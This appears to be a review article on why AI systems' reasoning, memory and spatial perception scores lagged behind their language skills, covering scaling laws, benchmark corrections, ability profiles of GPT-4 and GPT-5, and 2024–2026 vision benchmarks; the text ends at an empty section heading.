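# Reasoning, transfer and memory in AI systems: why scores lagged behind language and perception, and whether scaling closes the gap

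## What is being compared when AI abilities are called uneven?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has uneven abilities when it does well at some mental tasks and badly at others that people find no harder. Commercial AI systems were very uneven in the early 2020s. They wrote fluent prose and named objects in photographs well before they could plan reliably, work out an unfamiliar rule or remember what they had learned from one day to the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, uses the word "jagged" for systems that excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks. Many researchers took this pattern as evidence that making the systems bigger would not be enough. Part of the gap closed in 2025 and 2026, so claims about it need to specify the model and date.

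The comparison concerns industry systems, meaning the general models that commercial laboratories sell, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Purpose-built research systems work differently because their designers build knowledge of the problem into the program's structure. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same pattern detectors across a whole picture because an object can appear anywhere in it. The distinction is less clear when a general model writes code or calls a specialised program. Rezaee (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, that the language model then directs the computation while another program performs it. A high score in such cases is evidence about the combination, not the language model alone.

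### How a language model is made

Most industry systems are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts these weights.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers show the network a stretch of text, have it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) and compare the prediction with the token that followed. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has picked up grammar, geography and whatever else helps to predict text, without being taught any of it explicitly.

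Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones, and training adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences, or from an automatic check that a sum is right or that a program runs correctly. Training against automatic checks has been especially useful for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares a reasoning model with one that answers directly, using a riddle about something dark that lives high up until it meets a grinder, and dry until it drowns. The model answering directly proposed a sugar cube and invented reasons for it. The reasoning model checked a pencil, a candle and a coffee bean against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

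A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so using the model does not change them. One reason is that knowledge stored in weights is hard to edit. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a change of president. A person can learn the news from one sentence, but updating an LLM requires finding the parameters that store the fact and changing them so that related facts also change (the old president is now a former president) while most others stay the same. Further training on new material can also damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore collect feedback and release updated versions from time to time, or connect the model to a database of recent facts.

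Between updates, anything a model takes from its user must fit in the context window, the text and images it can take into account at one time. When the conversation ends, the contents are lost unless the harness (the software around the model that supplies its inputs, tools and notes) stores them and puts them back later. Chatbots that seem to remember their users usually rely on these stored notes.

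### Three things called scaling

For years "scaling" meant pretraining scaling: more parameters, more text and more computing power in the text-predicting stage. Its appeal rests on a regularity. As Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains, the prediction error, or loss, falls as a power law in each of these quantities, and a developer does best to increase parameters and text together. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) credits that recipe to Hoffmann and colleagues, whose 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla refined earlier laws by Kaplan and colleagues. A common form of the law is

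L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, E the error that no amount of training removes, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to experiments. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the term A/N^α, and another halving would take ten times as many again. Progress continues, at a steeply rising price. The formula has no term for planning or arithmetic, however. L measures error in predicting text, and a steady fall in L does not tell a developer which abilities will improve, or when.

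Reinforcement learning can grow too, and it follows a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on the question and found that results fit an S-shaped curve. In slightly changed notation it is

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

Here R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves, C the computing power used for reinforcement learning, R₀ the starting score and R_max the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k sets how steeply the curve climbs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one run predicted its course up to 100,000. R_max applies to one model and one set of training data, not to reinforcement learning in general. It can never exceed 1, because it is a share of problems solved,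 and a small engineering change (more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer) raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The computing power used for reinforcement learning started low and rose fast. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of pretraining compute for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and put the increase between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 at more than tenfold.

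Test-time compute is computing power spent while a model is answering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, lists the main ways to spend it: drawing several answers and choosing among them, deliberating for longer, searching over partial solutions, and checking results. Pretraining a better base model is a large one-time expense that improves every later answer, while test-time compute must be paid for with each question. In the chair's note to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described the model o3's breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he had until recently thought out of reach, and suggested that more computing power per problem might overcome earlier limits. The next year's edition found that improvements were coming increasingly from post-training and test-time compute, and less from model size alone.

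These ways of scaling can have different effects on the same test. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained chess models of 20 million to 680 million parameters and varied how much computing power went to each stage of training. Reinforcement learning consistently raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt. When the models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning helped less, and additional pretraining was often a better use of computing power. A claim that scaling works or has failed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what was scaled and how many attempts were allowed.

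### Formal and functional competence

Much of the debate uses Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence. Formal competence is command of a language's rules and patterns. A writer with formal competence writes "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", not "is asleep", even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb. Functional competence is the use of language to think and act in the world, and it draws on reasoning, knowledge, social understanding and keeping track of a situation. Their arithmetic example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which added two-digit numbers well but did much worse with three digits. It could write a grammatical sentence about a sum and still get the sum wrong.

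Evidence from the human brain motivates the distinction between language and reasoning. The brain areas that respond to sentences do not respond when people do arithmetic or follow a logical argument. Some people who have lost nearly all language after a stroke can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. If language and reasoning are separate in people, fluent text is poor evidence that a model can reason, and bad reasoning is equally poor evidence that it has failed to learn English.

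Mahowald and colleagues judged LLMs to be close to human level in formal English and patchy in everything functional. One small model, trained on roughly as much language as a child hears, scored 86% on a test of telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, against 89% for people. They also judged that formal competence rose sharply with more training data, while functional competence rose less consistently. Their assessment covers models up to GPT-4 and is now out of date. The distinction between formal and functional competence has held up better than the scores, with two qualifications. First, Mahowald and colleagues expressly did not claim that functional competence is out of reach for models trained on language, since people get so much of their own knowledge and reasoning through text. Second, a division found in brains need not exist in a neural network. *Are formal and functional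 linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) treats that as an open question, to be settled by examining the models' internal workings.

### The tests that filled up first

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of scoring, and researchers call it saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. This happened early in image recognition. From 2010, competitors in the ImageNet challenge sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported 4.94%, just under the 5.1% then on record for a human. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25% and, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organisers retired the classification contest.

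The human figure came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Another annotator, who practised on only 100, made errors on 12.0% of a smaller sample. More than a third of the first annotator's mistakes were failures at fine distinctions, in a set of categories that includes over 120 breeds of dog. A machine can therefore beat the human figure without seeing better than people do. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* makes the same point, noting that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects that people recognise easily.

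GLUE, a language test made up of nine English tasks, appeared in 2018. By July 2019 the best system scored 88.4, against 87.1 for people without special expertise, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). That paper introduced a harder replacement with eight tasks, on which people scored 89.8 and BERT, a leading language model of the day, scored 69.0. Models passed the human score on the new test in less than two years. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reported 89.9 for a single model and 90.3 for several models combined, which topped the public ranking in January 2021.

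A system can beat the human average without beating people on every task, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) rescaled each task to human level, added two diagnostic tests that the official average leaves out, and put DeBERTa at 0.987 of human performance. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) found the human baselines unreliable. On one reading task, people had answered 100 questions, about 3% of the set used to test the systems, and on another they had earned $3.60 an hour.

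Even so, the order in which systems reached human-level scores on different tests is hard to dismiss. While the leading systems scored above the human baseline on SuperGLUE, Tedeschi and colleagues listed the best result on MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems, as 54.2%, against 87% for people. This is harder to read as a history of industry systems, because the record-setters on SuperGLUE were specialists, with extra training on the benchmark's own tasks. ChatGPT, a general product tested without such training, scored only 58.0 on COPA, a task of choosing the likelier cause or effect. People scored 100 on COPA, and the best specialist scored 99.4.

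### Why 90% and 30% may not show a gap

Suppose a model scores 90% on one test and 30% on another. The difference might reflect ability. It might equally reflect how easy it is to guess, or how hard the test is for anyone. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test about industrial machines, shows the guessing problem at its simplest: a score of 50% demonstrates nothing where chance alone gives 50%, and demonstrates something where chance gives 25%. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) corrects for this with (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer, the score of a program that ignores the question and always gives the same reply. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) rescales between a trivial floor and the best result known to be attainable. With human performance as the upper mark, the correction becomes

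corrected score = (model − floor) / (human − floor)

so that 0% means no better than a trivial strategy and 100% means level with people.

In an invented error-spotting test, a model decides whether each sentence contains a mistake. People score 98%, and a program that always answers "no mistake" scores 85%, because 85% of the sentences are fine. In an invented puzzle test, the model has to state a hidden rule in its own words. Guessing scores close to zero, and ordinary adults solve 40% of the puzzles.

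| Invented test | Model | Floor | Human | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error spotting | 90% | 85% | 98% | 5/13 = 38% |
| Puzzles, against ordinary adults | 30% | 0% | 40% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Puzzles, against trained experts | 30% | 0% | 90% | 30/90 = 33% |

The order reverses when the model is compared with ordinary adults, so its apparent weakness becomes its relative strength. It flips back when the same model is compared with experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) similarly warns that its rescaled averages are comparable only when the reference scores are the same. The choice of person also changed the result on ImageNet, where the 2014 winner did worse than the well-practised annotator on the images they both labelled (6.8% error against 5.1%) and far better than the less practised one (5.8% against 12.0%).

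The correction also changes how the older language results compare with human performance. On SuperGLUE, always giving the most frequent answer earned 47.1, and humans scored 89.8. BERT's 69.0 was about three quarters of the human score, but only about 51% of the way from 47.1 to 89.8. On COPA, where each question has two options, ChatGPT's 58.0 becomes 16%.

Rescaling cannot correct for contamination, which is the presence of test items or near copies in the training data. Nor can it make a score from one attempt comparable with a score from sixteen, or a model without tools comparable with one whose harness supplies a calculator. It also treats every point between floor and human level as equally hard to gain, which is rarely true. These problems multiply when researchers combine scores for many abilities into a profile, such as the ten separate scores they have given GPT-4 and GPT-5.

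Some gaps are too large for guessing to explain. Setting the floor for MathQA at zero is the most generous assumption, because any higher floor lowers the corrected score of a system that trails people. Even on that assumption, the best system reached only 62% of human accuracy, while the leaders on SuperGLUE were past 100%. But whether the systems lacked the reasoning that MathQA requires or had less useful practice for it cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

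## What do ability profiles of whole systems show?

An ability profile scores a system's abilities separately, showing strengths and weaknesses that an overall score would hide. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) profiled OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 using the categories of human intelligence testing. They wanted to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) measurable, and defined it as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

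### Ten scores from a theory of human abilities

The categories come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, and people who are good at rotating shapes mentally tend to be good at other spatial tasks. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find these groups of related abilities. CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

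Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10 points out of 100, and divided the points among narrower skills. For on-the-spot reasoning, they gave 4 points to induction (finding a hidden rule), 2 to deduction, 2 to working out what other people believe, 1 to planning and 1 to adapting to feedback. Many points depend on a pass mark. To earn the 2 points for common sense, for example, a model must exceed 85% on a test of everyday physics and 80% on a test of everyday morality.

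| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Answering questions on a long document, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, hidden rules, planning a trip | 0 | 7 |
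| Working memory | Reordering a list, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Describing images, mentally rotating shapes | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribing speech, judging rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, copying and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
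| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Of the 30 points that separate the two models, 12 come from handling images and sound, which GPT-4 could not take in, and another 13 come from mathematics and reasoning. GPT-5 lost no points on mathematics and 3 on reasoning (2 for induction and 1 for adapting to feedback), so by 2025 the old complaint that language models write well but cannot think no longer fitted the scores. Its low scores were for vision and memory. The low vision score is surprising because image recognition was an early success for specialised systems, but recognising objects earns only some of the vision points, and GPT-5 got none for visual reasoning.

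Some of the weaknesses were specific to one company's model. GPT-5 earned none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), an article by one of the framework's co-authors and a journalist, reports that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in a factual test, and that Anthropic's Claude models did so far less often.

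### How firm is the total?

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so a person has to judge whether a system can do each task. The grader can rephrase questions to guard against contamination and switch to better tests as they appear. However, Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that two graders can arrive at different totals, and their table has no margins of error.

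Pass marks can also hide a good deal of partial skill. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial-reasoning test, where people averaged 88.9%. An OpenAI model from the previous year had scored 43.8%. GPT-5's profile score of 0 out of 2 for visual reasoning shows none of that progress.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to favour breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. If those three school subjects carried half the weight, its total would rise to 68%. If the two kinds of long-term memory carried half, it would fall to 43%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also starts from CHC theory, gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor abilities, while Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor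 skills out. The contrast between 97% on the school subjects and 40% on everything else is therefore more robust than the total, because it does not depend on how much weight each group receives.

### What one zero does to the average

An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with nine perfect scores and no ability to store memories would get 90%, though Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that it would suffer from a form of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

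M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The terms s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, written here as fractions between 0 and 1, and p controls how far a strength can compensate for a weakness. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At p = 0 Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which the lowest scores dominate. The coherence score is the average of M_p across that whole range:

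coherence = ½ ∫ M_p dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

A true zero would wipe out the product at p = 0 and force a division by zero below it, so Fourati replaces it with one in a million. GPT-5's geometric mean shows how much damage remains. With a perfect score for memory storage it would be 61%. The zero multiplies that figure by the tenth root of a millionth, about 0.25, and leaves 15%. At p = −1 the formula adds up reciprocals. The reciprocal of a millionth is a million, while those of the other nine scores add up to about 17, so the result is practically nothing. Over the whole range Fourati gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5. The scores in the table above give about 23%.)

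By this measure, a system with nine perfect scores and one zero would reach only about 38%. The small value substituted for zero also strongly affects the score. If GPT-5 had 1% for memory storage instead of the substituted 0.0001%, its coherence score would rise from 23% to about 36%, while its ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a point. A measure this sensitive to small differences near zero needs fine grading there, which pass marks do not provide.

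Fourati points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of roughly 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support for the coherence score, because the puzzles do not require lasting memory and the zero for lasting memory is the main reason the score is low. Whether strengths should compensate for weaknesses depends on the job, since working as someone's assistant for months requires lasting memory and proving a theorem in one sitting does not.

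### Do human categories fit machines?

CHC theory summarises differences among people, and the same clusters of abilities may not exist in machines. GPT-5 got full marks in reading but had no lasting memory, a combination that hardly occurs in people without brain damage. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that a human test adapted for machines may not measure the same property in them, and that the theory's success with people cannot settle whether it does. For example, a person repeating a list of digits backwards has to hold the digits in mind, whereas a language model has the whole list in its context window. The test may therefore measure the limits of a person's working memory but be a poor measure of a model's.

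The categories can still serve as a checklist of what people can do, whatever mechanism a machine uses to do it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, takes this approach. Its ten faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition.

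They would replace pass marks with a direct comparison between the AI system and a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Both would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools, and the system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of those people it outperforms. Using the same human reference group matters because changing it can reverse a comparison. A score of 50 would also mean the same thing for memory as for reasoning. The tasks would be unpublished, and an independent party would check them. So far this is only a proposal. The three profiles in the framework are hypothetical, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

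The two groups treat tools differently, which could change the memory score. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. Hendrycks and colleagues regard many such aids as "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness, as when a long context window substitutes for lasting memory. A chatbot that looks up its saved notes might do well on a memory test under the first approach and still lack the lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues mean. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that web access turns a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching.

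### A profile built from existing AI tests

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues re-sorted 19,535 questions from existing AI benchmarks. They didn't use human intelligence tests, partly because those tests were probably in the models' training data. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated each question from 0 to 5 on how much it demands each of 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight groups, because demanding questions tend to need many abilities at once. A statistical model then estimated each system's level on each ability from the questions it got right and wrong.

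The six systems tested were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini. One of them was also a rater, but it rated the questions, not the answers. The estimated levels below are averages over the six systems on a logarithmic scale.

| Ability | Accuracy on questions that need it | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) | 59.0% | 5.59 |
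| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory (of particular events) | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning (how actions and objects bring about results) | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence (tracking things that are out of view) | 45.8% | 0.29 |

The top of the table is consistent with the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, since semantic memory corresponds to the ability they call general knowledge. Semantic memory has little to do with storing new experiences, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

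The bottom of the table is harder to interpret. Accuracy on questions that need planning was almost the same as on questions that need language, because all the questions need some language and 94% need some planning. The estimated levels for the two abilities differ widely because the statistical model adjusts for how demanding each question is. Prunty and colleagues caution that a level-4 demand on one ability is not necessarily as hard as a level-4 demand on another. The three abilities with the lowest estimates were also the hardest for the model to separate from the rest.

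Comparing systems on the same ability avoids the problem of unequal scales. In planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next best system 2.37, while the six systems differed relatively little in knowledge and language. A newer model had therefore already reduced the weakness in planning. GPT-5 had scored its single point for planning in 2025, on tasks such as fitting flights and fixed dates into a holiday, but the workplace study tested GPT-5 nano, a smaller version, instead. The study also used mostly text questions and tested the models without tools, so it provides little evidence about agents that see, act and keep notes.

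Prunty and colleagues based their weights on questionnaires from 410 employees, who chose the abilities that mattered most for their main work activities and divided 100 points among them. Planning, language and several kinds of memory ranked near the top for almost every activity. The choice of weights hardly affected the ranking of systems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities. By contrast, GPT-5's total on the ten-part profile shifts easily.

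### Profiles of newer models

Other tests from 2026 gave different results on how uneven the models are. *AwarenessBench* (September 2026) found that performance varied markedly across mental functions within each model. *GIM* (May 2026) found that scores were broadly stable across seven categories, especially for GPT 5.4 Pro. But each GIM problem mixes several abilities and counts towards only one category, which would tend to even out the scores.

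No comparable profile appears to exist for models released since September 2026. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used the same ten-part framework in September. GPT-5's zero for memory storage therefore dates from October 2025, and newer systems may or may not share it. At that time, Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they thought would take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028.

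## Do the systems perceive as well as the comparison assumes?

The idea that AI systems perceive well but reason badly comes largely from two early successes, naming the objects in photographs and transcribing speech. Perception also includes judging how far away things are, how they are moving and whether an event is physically possible, and scores for these rose later. GPT-5 scored 4 out of 10 for vision in the ten-ability profile partly because of that delay. A model that cannot make out a puzzle will fail it however well it reasons, so some apparent failures of reasoning may have been failures of perception.

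Khoja and Hiscott compare older models' vision to that of a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second, long enough to recognise objects and describe the scene but too short to count things or mentally rotate a shape. They consider hearing an easier problem. Models have usually learned audio skills more easily than visual ones, and in 2025 the start-up Sesame AI had far better voice models than the largest AI companies. This suggests that the large companies had given sound a low priority rather than reached a limit.

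### Space and physics in 2024 and 2025

Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, adapted 15 tasks from psychology into a benchmark called SPACE. In five of them, a model watches a video of a walk through a building, then judges directions or distances between landmarks, picks the right map, retraces the route or finds a shortcut. The other ten are smaller puzzles, such as recognising a rotated shape. On the map task, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked the right map out of four 33.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for people.

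GPT-4o could nevertheless identify what was in many of the pictures. It averaged 92% when Ramakrishnan and colleagues asked which objects a picture contained and which were to the left of or above another. When they asked where an object would be for someone standing beside a second object and facing a third, it scored 26.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The spatial-reasoning scores that Khoja and Hiscott gave for GPT-4o (43.8%), GPT-5 (70.8%) and people (88.9%) come from part of SPACE. The human score matches the average for the eight picture puzzles on which Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested people. Each puzzle has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. If the scores come from those eight puzzles, GPT-4o is 29% of the way from chance to the human score, and GPT-5 is 72% of the way.

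MindCube, a benchmark of 21,154 questions, tests whether a model can combine several views of a scene into one layout (Wang, Yin and colleagues, *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*, 2025). The model sees a few photographs and answers questions about things that are out of view, such as what would be on the left after a quarter turn. Five people averaged 94.6% on a sample of 1,050 questions. GPT-4o scored 38.8%, while guessing would score about 32%.

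Khoja and Hiscott put GPT-5 at 59.7%, while Wang and colleagues' table lists 47.6%. *SpatialOPSD* (2026) reports 56.3% on the sample. That includes 94.5% on questions where the camera had turned on the spot, but only 38.2% on those where it had moved around an object in the middle of the scene.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests judgments of physical plausibility with a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations. Each scene comes in four versions, two possible and two impossible. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path and must change course if a brick is in the way, or carry on if there is no brick. Each movement is therefore possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model cannot succeed by learning which movements look odd.

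People judged 96.4% of the videos correctly by majority vote. GPT-4o scored 53.8% and the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, against 50% for guessing. These figures overstate the models' typical performance, because Bordes and colleagues reported each model's best run. V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns by predicting what comes next in a video, reached only 57.5%, so the weakness was not limited to language models.

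### Scores in 2026

At the start of 2026, the best models still struggled with visual tasks that young children can do. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 questions about matching shapes, following lines and imagining solid objects, written to depend as little as possible on language. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, below the six-year-olds in a pilot study and far below the adult average of 94.1%. It scored 13.2% on questions about which ends of tangled lines connect, compared with 89.5% for adults.

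Scores on MindCube have risen considerably. In October, *SpatialBrain* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reported 74.3% for GPT-5.5 and 67.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.6% with tools that reconstruct a scene in three dimensions and a store of experience about when to use them. In November, *SpatialMind* (2026) reported 71.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 56.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Small differences between models mean little, because the same model's score varies from paper to paper. Gemini 3 Pro scored 63.9% in *Spatial-TTT* (2026), 70.9% in *SpatialOPSD* and 75.1% in *World2Mind* (2026).

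GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does better still. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested it and five other leading models on 55 benchmarks, including the MindCube sample and *BabyVision*. The table gives Astra's scores on some of the abilities for which they had a human comparison.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with images | 92.5 | 78.7 |
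| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions and across views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic puzzles | 81.1 | 87.0 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |

This nearly reverses the old pattern, since recognition is now furthest behind people and mathematics is furthest ahead. However, Rasheed and colleagues deliberately chose benchmarks that leave current models room to improve, so the 77% does not mean that models have become worse at naming everyday objects. The other models were weaker at spatial reasoning, and the next best scored 77.2 in three dimensions and across views. Exact measurement also remained hard. When GPT-6 Astra reconstructed the geometry of a scene, its error was 2.3 times that of a specialised program.

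Recent evidence about physical plausibility is scarcer. No language model released in 2026 appears to have a published IntPhys 2 score. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested whether the internal activity of models that generate or encode video could be used to distinguish possible events from impossible ones. Accuracy ranged from about 55% to 68%.

High scores on one spatial test may not carry over to another. Zhou and colleagues list SenseNova-SI-1.1, a model specially trained on spatial tasks, at 85.7% on MindCube, well above GPT-5.6 Sol without tools. On SAT, a different spatial test, SenseNova-SI-1.1 scored 50.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.3%. MindCube has a public set of 10,000 training questions, so practice on similar questions could explain SenseNova-SI-1.1's higher score there. GPT-6 Astra's scores also varied by type of question. On 500 questions about everyday scenes in *Ropedia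 Xperience 2* (2026), it scored 91.6% on depth and 27.4% on distance. Its total of 71.8% was slightly below the score of the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The gap between models and people is widest when the answer is not visible in the picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on questions such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why a man in a video stopped running after a bus. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% in October 2026, and people scored 93.1%. Part of that difference arises because the researchers kept only 522 of 3,466 draft questions, dropping any on which the reviewers could not agree. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, scored only 30.0%, so this ability is also improving quickly.

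### The same puzzle in pictures and in words

Each puzzle in Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test, is a grid of figures with one missing. The solver has to find the rule behind the grid and choose the figure that completes it. According to Khoja and Hiscott, the top models of 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a text description of the puzzle than when given the image. They scored below most people when given the images and above most people when given the text.

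The rule is the same in both versions. A model that finds it from the text can do the logical part, so its failure on the image must come from an earlier step, such as seeing the shapes or choosing which features matter. A low score on the image version is therefore poor evidence of weak logic. But the text may also make the puzzle easier. Someone who writes "two black triangles, then three" has already chosen number, shape and colour as the features that matter and left out each triangle's position on the page. People taking the test have to make that choice themselves, so a high score on the text version does not prove that a model with better vision could do the whole task.

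SPACE allows a cleaner comparison because nearly all its tasks also come in a text version, with grids of characters in place of pictures. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested people on both versions. In one task, blocks light up in sequence and the solver has to recall the order. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.5% with pictures and 97.5% with text, while people scored 100% on both. In another, the solver combines two grids of dots according to a rule. Claude scored 48.0% with pictures and 91.5% with text, while people scored 98% on both. On these tasks, the model could remember a sequence and apply a rule, and the pictures caused most of its errors.

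Other tasks stayed hard in text, so poor visual perception cannot explain the failures on them. GPT-4o averaged 91% on questions about what the text maps contained, such as the positions of obstacles and landmarks. But after a series of these maps presented a walk through a building, it judged directions correctly only 28.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. People scored 66.7%. GPT-4o also completed only 21.5% of text mazes, although it had access to the whole maze throughout.

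MindCube provides similar evidence from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When Wang and colleagues replaced the photographs with a correct map of each scene, showing the positions of the objects and the camera, the model's score fell from 37.8% to 32.0%. Letting it also reason in words before answering raised the score to only 41.4%, so knowing the layout was not enough. In a separate experiment, replacing the photographs with detailed captions about where things stood lowered the scores of three models by 4 to 11 points. Text helps when it supplies information that a model missed in the picture, but it can hurt when it leaves some out.

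### Why a bigger grid can be harder

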